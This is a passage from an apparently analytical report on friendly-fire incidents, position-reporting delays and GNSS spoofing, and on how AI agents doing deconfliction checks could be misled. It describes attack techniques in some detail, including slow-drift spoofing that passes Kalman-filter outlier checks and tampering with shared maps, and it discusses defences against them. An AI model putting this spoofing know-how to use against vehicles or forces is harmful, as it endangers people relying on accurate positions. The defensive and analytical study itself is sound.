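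The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same cause, also from unnamed defence officials, and adds that the controller failed to re-enter the target's coordinates. In Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, the receiver itself began transmitting the wrong aim point to the aircraft. In Loeb's more detailed account, the controller called in the position himself. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a person who reads out coordinates has a chance to notice that they are wrong.

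When Loeb wrote, a Central Command spokesman said the investigation into the December strike had not yet cleared its review. A few days later the military published findings on ten cases of friendly fire and civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but the Lawrence Journal-World's *Death of U.S. soldier in Operation Anaconda investigated as friendly fire* (2002) reports that the strike was still under review. No later official publication appears to have confirmed the battery explanation, so it depends on officials who spoke anonymously, though nobody seems to have offered a competing one.

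The number of dead is uncertain. Loeb gives five Afghans, the Pentagon at first said six, Frontline's *Friendly Fire* says at least 23, and the Los Angeles Times arrived at about 25 after interviewing survivors and Karzai's brother. Central Command's chief spokesman did not dispute the highest figure, saying, "We do not have good numbers."

If the battery story is right, this is a real case of friendly coordinates ending up in the target field. The receiver gave its own location correctly, unlike the invented observer's receiver in the theory section. A deconfliction check that included the command post's position would have found a distance of about zero between the post and the target and blocked the strike, even if that position had come from the same receiver. An AI agent that compared each target with the position of the person requesting the strike would probably have caught the error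 too.

The earlier F/A-18 request offered another way to catch the error. If both requests were for the same outpost, an agent could have converted the first set of coordinates into decimal degrees, sparing the controller a second calculation. It could also have noticed that the second set gave a different location. That difference alone would not prove a mistake, because controllers often move from one target to the next, so the agent would still have had to ask.

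Loeb's official called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and blamed training, because soldiers needed to know what the receiver did after a battery change. A designer might instead blame the screen. If the receiver labels its own location "own position", the label warns a tired operator, and an agent can test for it. An agent that receives only two numbers cannot tell which kind of position they describe.

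The same thing can happen even when every procedure is followed. On 5 December 2006, a US Navy F/A-18 supporting British troops in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, attacked a trench where Royal Marines had dug in, killing one of them. Rasmussen, who interviewed the pilot, writes that the pilot had precise GPS coordinates from the controller on the ground and clearance to drop.

### The strobes that the bomber could not see

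Soldiers can also mark themselves with infrared strobes, small flashing lights invisible to the naked eye but visible through night-vision equipment. A strobe needs no network or satellite, so it could serve as an independent check on a map. On 9 June 2014 that check failed, and a US B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and an Afghan sergeant in southern Afghanistan.

According to FEDweek's *Poor Communication, Execution Led to Friendly Fire Incident*, which describes the military investigation, US and Afghan troops were finishing an operation to stop insurgents disrupting an election when six of them moved to high ground and fired at enemy positions. A bomber crew saw the muzzle flashes and asked the ground controllers about infrared strobes, which would have shown that the men were friendly. The answer was "Negative". The controllers did not realise that the aircraft's targeting pod,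 the camera used to find and follow targets, could not detect the strobes.

The missing strobe was therefore worthless as evidence. Even when working properly, that pod would have shown no strobe for either a friend with one or an enemy without one, so the likelihood ratio was 1.

The Washington Times (2014) gives a slightly different reason, that the B-1B was flying too high to detect the soldiers' signals. Both reasons could be true, for example if the crew might have seen the strobes through night-vision goggles from closer in. Flying lower would help if the problem was distance, but not if the camera does not register that kind of light.

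Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, the investigating officer for Central Command, wrote that the key members of the mission "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC’s Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*. He said this resulted in poor situational awareness and improper target identification, and that the team had failed to understand what its own systems could do. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014) describes communication breakdowns and misunderstandings between the ground forces and the aircrew.

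The services then disagreed about blame. The Washington Times reported in October 2014 that the Army had moved to end the careers of two leaders of the Special Forces team, saying they had not known exactly where the five Americans were. The two men filed a rebuttal that put all the blame on the bomber's crew. In December the head of Army Special Operations Command cleared them. Soon afterwards the Air Force concluded that its own men were not to blame either, although a commander had taken administrative action over mistakes made during the operation, according to The Washington Times (2015).

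The dispute does not affect the technical lesson, which holds regardless of whose duty it was to know about the pod. But the Army's complaint about its own leaders points to a separate weakness. If the team's leaders did not know where the six men had gone, no map that relied on their reports could have shown the men's positions correctly.

An AI agent with a list of what each sensor can detect could have handled the strobe question better than the people did, by answering "this aircraft cannot see strobes" instead of "no strobes". Such a list is simple to write for a few aircraft, but keeping it correct for every pod, software version and height takes more work. An agent with an outdated list would repeat the 2014 error with more confidence.

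### A company farther north than anyone thought

On 23 March 2003, the fourth day of the ground war in Iraq, US Air Force A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at the southern city of Nasiriyah. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004), which draws on a 900-page investigation report, the Marine air controller who called in the attack was south of the company and believed his own unit was the farthest north.

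He could therefore reach the wrong conclusion without a false reading. This was again identification by exclusion, but here one mistaken belief left a whole company off the list of friendly units.

Ten Marines died in the fighting there, but the A-10s may not have killed all of them. Iraqi forces were also firing at the company, and investigators found it almost impossible to say exactly how the men had died, according to the New Zealand Herald. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications links and a battle plan that changed as events unfolded among the contributing factors, and says the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had.

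An agent working from the written plan would have made the same mistake as the controller if the plan put his unit in front. To avoid it, the agent would have needed the company's current position, or a rule that "no friends ahead" stops being valid when the plan changes.

### Seconds for one vehicle, minutes for the rest

Blue force tracking should have closed such gaps, and by 2003 many US units had it. *Beyond the Wild Blue-On-Blue* (Gebara, 2006), a US Air Force major's staff-college paper, approvingly quotes the defence writer Daniel Goure's description of the FBCB2 system as an always-on, near-real-time picture of the battlefield. But troops who used FBCB2 in Iraq told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their own position updated on the map within 10 to 15 seconds, while the positions of other friendly forces took several minutes. Even simple messages had to be sent in segments.

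If "several minutes" means three to five, a unit covers these distances before the map catches up:

| Speed | Own position, 10–15 seconds old | Others' positions, 3–5 minutes old |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h (on foot) | 11–17 metres | 200–333 metres |
| 30 km/h | 83–125 metres | 1.5–2.5 kilometres |
| 60 km/h | 167–250 metres | 3–5 kilometres |

These are upper limits, because a unit that turns or stops ends up closer to its old position. But a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 500 metres, the theory section's limit for a deconfliction check, in one minute. On the 2003 network, such a check would have been reliable for infantry on foot but not for most moving vehicles.

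The difference between the two delays is also misleading. A crew who see their own symbol keeping up with them have reason to think the map is current, although every other symbol may be minutes old. An AI agent in that vehicle could draw the same conclusion if it tested the feed by comparing its own symbol with the position from its own receiver.

An agent can correct for some of the delay by moving each symbol forward at its last known speed and heading. This removes most of the error for a vehicle that continues along the same road but increases it for one that turns back. If a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h turns back right after its last report, then after three minutes the agent would place it 1.5 kilometres ahead of the reported position when it is 1.5 kilometres behind. The error would be three kilometres, compared with 1.5 without the correction. A safety limit that widens as the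 report ages avoids this error but blocks more ground, as already described.

Both corrections work only if the message includes the time when the receiver measured the position. If a relay replaces that time with the time of arrival, a five-minute-old position looks new.

Many units did not appear on the map. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps in the invasion, called FBCB2 extraordinarily successful but told Congress that it had "thin fielding". There had been too little time to build more sets, and the satellites did not have the capacity to support them. The Marines had their own network, which relied on line-of-sight relay towers, and fast-moving troops often went out of range.

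Any check that measures distance from map symbols can leave vehicles unprotected when only some of them carry trackers. If only the first vehicle in a column of 20 has one, and the vehicles are 100 metres apart, a 500-metre limit around its symbol covers the first six. It does not protect the other 14, although the map shows the unit in the right place.

The systems that did exist often could not exchange data. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts as many as nine blue force tracking systems in the 2003 war, and Goure counts more than 60 command-and-control systems, each with its own protocols. Pilots mostly learned where friendly troops were by radio or by looking. Gebara coordinated an attack with 24 satellite-guided bombs on Baghdad that year and wrote that it felt horrible to rely on someone else for deconfliction. He wanted ground positions in the cockpit, but he also warned that late,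 inaccurate or even cluttered position data might itself cause friendly fire.

The Air Force planned to test a cockpit display of friendly ground positions in 2004. An adviser to the experiment said the system would have to filter the data, or pilots would have "a display with nothing but dots on it". But filtering can hide a friendly unit whose reported position is out of date. Suppose the display shows only friends within two kilometres of the target, and a friendly vehicle is at the target while its symbol lags three kilometres behind. The filter removes the symbol, and the pilot sees an empty screen. An AI agent that summarises the map for a commander would filter in much the same way. It could reduce the danger by filtering on where each unit might be now instead of its last reported position.

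The Army also planned to combine FBCB2 with data from the Air Force's JSTARS aircraft, whose radar follows moving vehicles on the ground. The Army's project manager said the two systems could add credibility to each other. But late reports and vehicles without trackers were both common on the 2003 network, so a radar track without a friendly symbol was weak evidence of an enemy.

### False data inside the network

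In all these cases the people and equipment were on the same side, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An adversary who got into the network could cause the same errors deliberately, without interfering with satellite signals.

False positions are easiest to insert into a network that does not authenticate, meaning that it does not check whether a sender is who it claims to be. AIS, the public system through which ships report their positions, is one such network. In June 2021 it showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa, as USNI News reported at the time. The falsified positions were those of real warships, but AIS is an open civilian system that no competent force would use alone to locate friendly forces.

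Military networks use secret keys to keep out strangers with transmitters. Somebody who captures a working radio can still send messages, because its keys stay valid until its owners report the loss and cancel them. Keys also don't guarantee that a reported position is accurate. A digital signature, a code that only the sending device can produce, proves which device sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but a device can sign a false position if its receiver supplies one.

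Intruders could also attack the server that collects the reports and sends out the shared map. With a stolen account, they could move or delete many symbols at once. Units that check only that the map came from the server would accept the altered version. They would notice the change if each report kept its original signature all the way to the user, but every system along the way would have to preserve that signature. When dozens of systems use different protocols, a converter between two of them may discard it.

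Data can also get lost between systems without an intruder, as the Mode 5 identities did in the Pentagon's 2013 exercise. An agent that gets its data through several converters cannot directly see what each one has changed.

### The Army's memo of 2025

The best-known recent security review of such a network covers Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which the US Army is developing to give commanders data from many sources. Anduril leads a team that includes Palantir and built a prototype. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Army memo from September that called the prototype "very high risk".

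According to Reuters, the memo criticised the prototype for letting any authorised user reach all its applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment, and a review of one found 25 serious weaknesses in its code. The memo warned that an adversary could gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

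The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped find and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. None of the three denied that the problems existed when the Army wrote the memo. Security reviews are meant to find such problems in prototypes, so the memo is poor evidence about the system a year later.

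It also describes weaknesses rather than an attack. Most of the complaints Reuters reported are about who could see data. An intruder would have to change data as well as read it to falsify a friendly position, and the published account contains no report that anyone did so or that a tester tried.

There appears to be no public case in which someone falsified a friendly position inside a military network and a strike on that force followed. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because armed forces have good reasons to keep such an intrusion secret and might not recognise one. A symbol that an intruder has moved by two kilometres looks the same on the screen as one that is four minutes late, and a target grid that an intruder has overwritten with the observer's own position looks the same as the mistake of 2001. To tell them apart, investigators would need a record of who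 changed which entry and when. According to the memo, the Army's prototype kept no such record.

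## Records across many events: spoofed signals, equipment failures and friendly-fire counts

Civil aircraft and ships broadcast their positions for anyone to receive, whereas armed forces do not publish the position reports on their networks. Researchers have used the civil broadcasts to measure how often positions from satellite navigation are wrong, and by how much.

### Interference in aircraft data

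Airliners transmit their identity, position and speed through a system called ADS-B. Most take the position from the GPS receiver alone, without combining it with data from the aircraft's motion sensors, so a false satellite signal makes them broadcast a false position even if the cockpit instruments have rejected it. In *Navigating Turbulence*, Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025) analysed almost a year of these messages from a network of more than 7,000 ground receivers.

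They distinguished jamming from spoofing by their effects. Each position message includes a grade for the reliability of the fix, and jamming usually drops it from above 6 to 0. Spoofing makes the reported position jump, or produces an impossible speed or an inconsistent altitude. To exclude faults in single aircraft, they kept only false locations that several aircraft had reported.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says interference around conflict zones began to rise in February 2022, but widespread spoofing of aircraft began only in autumn 2023, according to Felux and colleagues. From about May 2024 it affected 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day. By September the number had fallen below 500, mainly because spoofing declined in the Middle East and around the Black Sea.

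Counts that include jamming are much larger. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper that the UN's aviation body put before its member states, covers six air traffic regions around the Baltic. The share of flights with interference rose from about 7.5 per cent in May 2024 to 27.4 per cent in April 2025, when it affected 41,282 flights. The figures came from six countries in the region, which had an interest in the outcome, but the International Telecommunication Union had also concluded that the sources were in Russia. According to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025), Jari Pontinen, Finland's civil aviation chief, described the interference as "mostly jamming, but quite a bit of spoofing", so aircraft there seem to lose their position more often than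 they receive a false one.

Whether spoofing is still growing depends on the measure. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, found more spoofing events in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of flight time affected. Both can happen when new transmitters appear in airspace with little traffic and one under a busy route becomes less active. A BB.LV news report, *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026), cites the US Federal Aviation Administration for a figure of nearly 1,000 spoofing cases a day worldwide in 2025.

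### Interference in ship data

Ships report their positions through AIS, an open system that in 2021 showed two warships off Sevastopol while they were in port. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its earlier speed and heading, and flagged any report that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports in half an hour were implausible. To distinguish spoofing from jamming, which tends to leave gaps in the reports, and from a faulty transponder, which affects one ship, they then looked for places where the episodes of several ships coincided.

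This produced 31 zones. The evidence for spoofing was strong in 22 of them, and 13 of those matched outside reports. In the table, the lower figure for ships counts only sustained episodes, and the higher one includes any single implausible report.

| Area and period | Who measured | Affected | Where the false positions lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliningrad, December 2024 | Felux and colleagues | Over 3,000 flights | In Kaliningrad, from cruising aircraft about 220 km away |
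| Rostov, November 2024 to February 2025 | ICAO | 293 flights | On a circle around the city |
| Black Sea, November 2024 to February 2025 | Raymaker and colleagues | 902–2,297 ships | On circles near the coast, with some jumps of hundreds of kilometres |
| Israel and the Red Sea, same period | Raymaker and colleagues | 58–1,002 ships | At an airport in Jordan, or on straight lines tens of kilometres long |

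*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study of ship reports from December 2025 to February 2026, found similar displacements. Near St Petersburg, reported positions typically jumped about 50 kilometres, though some jumped only about 10. Ships in Haifa harbour were shown at the same Jordanian airport as a year earlier. In the Strait of Hormuz, more than 1,100 vessels reported GPS interference within 24 hours, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

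False positions can have physical consequences. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its reported track had shifted onto a straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships on a line at exactly the same latitude five months earlier.

An AI agent could easily catch these jumps, because a friendly vehicle cannot suddenly be at an airport in another country. A displacement of 800 metres, which would defeat the deconfliction check in the theory section, is below the ship study's 5-kilometre threshold. This is one reason Raymaker and colleagues call their counts a lower bound. These records therefore miss the small displacements that are most dangerous for a strike on the ground.

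A lower threshold would bring more false alarms. Even with a threshold of 5 kilometres, 36 per cent of the vessels had at least one report that far from their predicted position, but only 2,663, or less than 1 per cent, had a sustained episode. If a military feed were equally noisy, an agent that treated every jump as spoofing would flag more than a third of friendly units. Requiring several units to jump together reduces false alarms, but Winkel and colleagues used such a rule and still flagged a daily pattern around Amsterdam that probably came from data errors.

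### Civil receivers and military ones

Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* that ADS-B can reveal spoofing of only one civil GPS signal. A fighter jet that uses encrypted signals and checks them against its motion sensors might fly past a transmitter that spoofs airliners and be unaffected, so counts of spoofed airliners may overstate the danger to well-equipped forces. The counts are a better guide to the danger to the commercial drones, phones and tablets that soldiers also use.

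In other ways the civil counts understate the danger, because they cover only places where civilians travel. Lo and colleagues found almost daily spoofing near the border between India and Pakistan, then a gap in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries were fighting in the air. They think the gap appeared because airliners were avoiding the area, not because the spoofing had stopped. Inside GNSS reports that Indian electronic warfare units were then interfering with satellite signals to hamper Pakistani military aircraft, but does not say whether this worked. Felux and colleagues say their method cannot detect an attack on a single aircraft, which a capable enemy could steer slowly off course.

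The transmitters near Smolensk are probably meant for drones or cruise missiles, not airliners. Lo and colleagues infer this from the false track, which moves at about 200 kilometres an hour, close to the cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone. This suggests another route to friendly fire. A force that spoofs satellite signals to protect itself from drones may also shift the displayed positions of its own units nearby, if those units rely on civil receivers.

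The effects of spoofing can also outlast the attack. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea, and 10 per cent were still reporting severely degraded navigation when they reached the ocean. Some equipment apparently does not recover until someone restarts it. Spoofing can also make GPS time differ from an aircraft's internal clock and disrupt data links that depend on exact time. These civil findings support the concern that clock errors could stop an IFF transponder from replying, although none of these studies measured IFF.

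### What authenticated signals protect

The newest military GPS signal, called M-code, follows a pattern that depends on a secret key. A receiver with the key generates the same pattern and uses it to pick out the signal. Someone without the key cannot create a new signal that the receiver will accept.

Secret keys do not suit a service for the whole world, because everyone would have to hold them. Galileo, the European satellite system, instead delays the release of its keys. For each message *i*, the satellite sends the navigation data with a short tag, and reveals the key some time later:

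tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, dataᵢ)  and  Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

MAC is a function that turns a key and some data into a tag. H is a one-way function, easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When the key arrives, the receiver applies H repeatedly until it reaches an earlier key it already trusts, then recalculates the tag. A forger cannot produce the right tag in time, because the key is still secret when the message is due. The receiver's clock has to be roughly right, or a forger could use keys the satellite has already released.

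Neither kind of protection is universal. US satellites have carried M-code since 2005, but receivers for it have reached weapons and vehicles much more slowly, so one force may use M-code, older encrypted signals and civil signals at the same time. Galileo's authentication service became operational in 2025, but it does not help most airliners because the major manufacturers' avionics use only GPS, according to Felux and colleagues. They also describe the service as less effective than military encryption.

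Replay gets around both, because an attacker can record genuine signals in one place and retransmit them without knowing any key. The receiver then measures the distance from each satellite to the recording antenna, plus a delay that is the same for every signal. It mistakes the delay for an error in its own clock, so it calculates the antenna's position and the wrong time. Two friendly vehicles that accept the same replay would both report that position. Receivers can look for other signs of replay, such as signals that all arrive from one direction.

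Jamming still works against authenticated signals if it is strong enough. Felux and colleagues note that an attacker can easily target several satellite systems at once, so using more than one protects less than it seems to. ICAO's paper reports measured interference in the main bands of GPS, Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems, so two systems that agree may both be wrong for the same reason.

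Authentication also cannot catch errors that occur after the signal reaches the receiver. An authenticated signal would have made no difference in the battery case of December 2001, because the receiver's own position was apparently correct. An AI agent would still benefit from receiving the authentication result with each position, because it could then use a wider safety limit around units whose signals had failed the test or had not been tested.

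### Tests of identification equipment

Public test reports describe IFF faults but seldom give their frequency. DOT&E's *Patriot* (2016), an annual assessment by the Pentagon's test office, covers a new version of the Patriot software intended partly to improve Mode 5 identification and reduce false tracks. In developmental tests in 2015 and 2016, the new version sent too many IFF questions and identified aircraft less well than the previous one. The Army changed the software, and the next round of tests was to check the repair.

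Extra questions add to the congestion that can make a transponder miss a critical one. The same tests showed that Patriot did not always classify targets or transmit messages correctly. But most of the targets in the ground tests were simulated, and developmental testing is meant to find faults, so the results do not describe the finished system. Tests of three earlier versions had also found the operators' training inadequate for complex engagements. In 2016, more than ten years after the 2003 shootdowns, DOT&E was still recommending that the Army improve that training.

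The report gives no failure rate for IFF, and establishing a useful one would take a lot of testing. If *n* independent interrogations of friendly aircraft all succeed, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 fail would take about 30,000 independent interrogations without a failure. Ten aircraft answering 3,000 times each would not be enough, because a wrong key or broken transponder would affect all 3,000 answers from one aircraft.

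The blue force tracking figures in the previous section are even less precise, because they are delays that soldiers reported from Iraq rather than results of a controlled test.

### Friendly-fire shares by war

The Office of Technology Assessment found that friendly fire caused a much higher share of casualties than military writers had long assumed, wherever doctors or investigators had examined individual cases. The usual assumption was about 2 per cent.

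| US deaths examined | Share from friendly fire | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | A battalion doctor's records of 99 deaths |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | Survey of 392 deaths |
| Vietnam, 1967–68 | At least 10% | 500 autopsies, counting only four types of weapon that the enemy was unlikely to have |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 24% | 35 deaths out of 148 (146 in one of the study's tables) |

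Autopsies on about a quarter of the Bougainville dead showed that friendly fire had killed 24 per cent of them, well above the share in the full survey. Closer examination may have found more cases, or friendly fire may have been worse in the final month, when doctors carried out the autopsies.

The Gulf War figure looks alarming partly because few Americans died overall. The war was short, and almost everyone firing was in the coalition. American tank shells also contained depleted uranium, which left traces on whatever they hit, so investigators could identify cases that would have gone undetected in earlier wars. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, by absolute measures, friendly fire was no worse than before.

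A single event can also change a percentage based on 35 deaths. One malfunctioning missile killed seven Marines, and without those deaths the share would be about 20 per cent. The 24 per cent excludes allied deaths, including those of nine British soldiers killed when American aircraft hit their vehicles.

Later counts cannot extend the table because they measure other things. The 18 per cent for Patriot in 2003 is a share of engagements, and the three F-15Es over Kuwait were about 4 per cent of the 81 US aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in the 2026 war with Iran. Calculating a share of deaths for the wars since 2001 would require the same examination of each case. This is difficult for deaths among allied forces, as the conflicting estimates of Afghan dead from the strike near Kandahar show.

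These percentages don't measure the chance that an AI agent will hit a friend. The circumstances of friendly hits are more useful for judging that, and the best data on them come from exercises in which lasers recorded who hit whom. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, researchers studied 83 mock battles and found 18 friendly hits by direct fire. Knowing where neighbouring units were would have prevented nine of them, and knowing the positions of isolated friendly vehicles would have prevented another six. Only the remaining three, in which friend and enemy were close together, would have required an identification device to prevent.

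Accurate positions could thus have prevented five in six of these cases, which suggests that false positions could do more damage on the ground than a failed identification. The sample is small and dates from the 1980s, and the lasers did not simulate artillery. In separate records from the centre, 3.6 per cent of artillery missions hit friendly troops. Only about a third of missions hit anything, so this is roughly one in ten of those that did.

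The 1991 records also include a case in which a radar-seeking missile changed targets by itself. It lost the Iraqi radar it was following, searched for it again and locked on to an American one, wounding two soldiers.

### Why the counts do not join up

No public dataset links spoofing to friendly fire. Spoofing records give times and places but cover civil traffic, while friendly-fire records list weapons and victims but not the state of satellite signals. To connect the two, investigators would need receiver logs from the units involved, which are often secret or lost.

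The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. If five such strikes had happened, and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public as a spoofing case, the chance that none would be publicly known is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Losses of crewed aircraft are harder to hide, so it is unlikely that spoofing has often caused those. But the cause can stay secret even when the loss is public, as over Kuwait. For artillery, drones and small ground units, the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence.

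A lack of recorded accidents is even weaker evidence about AI agents, because the friendly-fire counts come mostly from wars fought before armed forces had them. It would be reassuring only if there had been many occasions for an accident.

Even a dataset that joined spoofing records to friendly-fire records could mislead, because armies spoof most where the fighting is heaviest. Raymaker and colleagues found that peaks in false ship positions off Gaza coincided with escalations in the war. Heavy fighting also causes friendly fire through confusion, haste and the number of weapons in use, so spoofing and friendly fire would rise together even if spoofing never misdirected a shot. A fair comparison would need records of strikes made in equally heavy fighting with and without interference, including strikes that hit the right target, which nobody has a reason to investigate.

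## Laboratory and simulation experiments: spoofing systems that combine several sensors

Engineers often respond to spoofing by adding motion sensors, a laser scanner or a radar, on the theory that a vehicle with these can detect an implausible satellite position. In tests on recordings, in simulators and with real vehicles, combining sensors has worked far better against crude spoofing than against slow or well-timed attacks.

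### How a Kalman filter checks a position

Most of these systems use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of position and of how uncertain that estimate is. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) surveyed 18 robotics papers on multi-sensor positioning in *Drift with Devil* and found that 14 used a Kalman filter.

The filter repeats four steps. It predicts the vehicle's current position from the last estimate and the motion sensors, then subtracts this prediction from the new satellite position. If the difference is too large to be ordinary noise, it rejects the measurement as an outlier. Otherwise it moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. In one dimension:

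K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Here P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction, R is the variance of the measurement, and K is the weight that the measurement gets. The usual outlier check rejects a measurement if

(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.84

which happens to about 5 per cent of genuine measurements.

If P is 1 square metre and R is 3, then K is a quarter and the check rejects any measurement more than 3.9 metres from the prediction. A false signal that suddenly puts the vehicle 100 metres to one side gives a test value of 2,500, so the filter discards it. But if the false position moves sideways by only 20 centimetres a second, and the filter takes one measurement a second, the gap between prediction and measurement settles at 0.8 metres, ignoring random noise. The test value is then 0.16, so the filter accepts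 every false position and its estimate follows them. The estimate is 99 metres off after 500 seconds. After a little over an hour it is off by 800 metres, the displacement that defeated the deconfliction check in the theory section, and the filter's own error estimate is still below one metre.

The standard check misses a gradual error because it tests each measurement separately. Genuine differences scatter around zero, whereas those caused by spoofing are always on the same side. In this example, the average of 100 genuine differences would usually lie within 0.4 metres of zero, so a monitor that averaged the differences over a few minutes would probably detect a steady 0.8 metres.

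### The take-over effect

A second source of position should correct an estimate that drifts. Driverless cars can get one from lidar, a laser scanner whose readings the software matches to a detailed map. Shen and colleagues tested the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese driverless-car system. The software combines GPS, lidar and motion sensors and has a published error of about 5 centimetres. They describe their work as the first security study of such software.

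The researchers first searched for the most damaging false GPS positions in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76 per cent of the stretches, even the best attack could not move the estimated position by 0.9 metres, the shift needed to put a car off a local road. The five lidar readings between each GPS reading and the next corrected most of the error. On a synthetic drive with no sensor noise, the largest shift was less than 8 centimetres. The common belief that combining sensors protects against GPS spoofing was therefore right most of the time.

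In 14 per cent of the stretches, however, the shift exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The false GPS positions came to dominate the estimate until the filter rejected the lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. With the earlier numbers, once the estimate was 4 metres from the truth, a second sensor of the same quality that reported the true position would fail the check, and the filter would discard the one source that could have corrected the estimate.

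Take-over happened mainly when the filter's estimate was already uncertain and the lidar software reported low confidence. In the numerical example, P rises by 0.25 each second without an accepted measurement. After a minute it is 16 instead of 1, and the filter accepts a jump of 8.5 metres and moves 84 per cent of the way towards it. Anything that cuts off good measurements, such as jamming or an outlier check that is too strict, therefore gives the next false one more influence. *SSD* (2025), a study of attacks on drone navigation, also reports that a false satellite input of the same size disturbed the combined position more during manoeuvres than in straight flight.

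Shen and colleagues then simulated an attacker who waits for a weak period before increasing the false offset. They tested two goals, moving the car off the road and moving it into the oncoming lane. Using six recordings of real sensor data, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset, they measured the share of starting moments from which an attack of up to two minutes succeeded.

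| Test | Off the road | Oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest result of the six | 97% | 91.3% |
| Settings chosen in advance on other recordings, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false positions against Apollo's filter | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Random false positions against two less accurate filters | 97.4% and 95.9% | 92.4% and 72.5% |

The 91.3 per cent is from the paper's abstract, while the lowest figure in its detailed results is 91.1. Both numbers in the top row are for an attacker who happens to have the best settings for that particular drive, so the second row better indicates what a prepared attacker could expect. The last two rows show how much filter quality matters. Apollo's filter resisted random false positions almost completely, but two general-purpose robotics filters, with natural errors of one to two metres, did not.

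The study assumes a capable attacker who follows the car in another vehicle, measures its true position to within centimetres in real time, and fully controls the position that its GPS receiver reports. The car also has to steer constantly towards the centre of its lane, because that steering turns an error in its estimated position into a movement on the road. The five KAIST recordings lacked the map that the lidar software needs, so the researchers substituted a lidar that always reported the true position, which they regard as harder for the attacker. They ran the complete driving software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier or a traffic sign, but did not attack a real car.

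### A check the filter does not use

Members of the same group later repeated the attack and developed a defence. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023), more than 98 per cent of 562 simulated attacks succeeded. The attacks started at different moments within four recordings, so they confirm the effect under fewer than 562 distinct conditions.

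The defence compares the combined position with the lane markings seen by a camera. In normal driving the two never differed by more than 0.6 metres, and under attack they moved apart. The defence detected every attack, on average before the car was half a metre off, and raised no false alarms. The researchers selected the alarm threshold on the same recordings, which makes a perfect score easier to get. The perfect score also held on a separate night drive with 98 attacked and 98 normal stretches, although zero false alarms in 98 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

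The camera worked as a defence because the combined estimate did not already use its data. Shen and colleagues say a good defence must rely on a source outside the filter, since an attack that defeats the filter may already exploit the weaknesses of every source inside it. Lane detection cannot help on roads without markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on such roads.

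A spoofing check based on a model of how the car moves did little better than guessing. The method, which other researchers had developed for drones and small robots, predicts a vehicle's position from its control commands. On a winding road, its prediction was off by about a metre within one second, and a shift of half a metre is enough to take a car out of a narrow lane. The method had worked on small robots when the attacker was trying to move them about 50 metres.

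Detecting the attack was also not enough to make the car safe. In one test the car braked when the alarm sounded but kept steering by the corrupted estimate, and on one highway recording over 75 per cent of the attacks still reached their goal. The full defence gave less weight to whichever source was pulling the car further from the centre of the lane, and stopped every car within its lane. An AI agent that flags a friendly position as doubtful but still uses it in a deconfliction check would fail in the same way as the car that kept steering by the corrupted estimate.

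### A drone and a yacht

Researchers at the University of Texas had already spoofed real vehicles, with their owners' consent. In June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, they took control of a small helicopter drone from a transmitter about 620 metres away. The drone was a standard model with a Kalman filter that combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. When the false signal made the drone appear to be drifting one way, it flew the other way to compensate. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys conclude in *Drone Hack* (2012) that a spoofer can hijack a fairly sophisticated civil drone.

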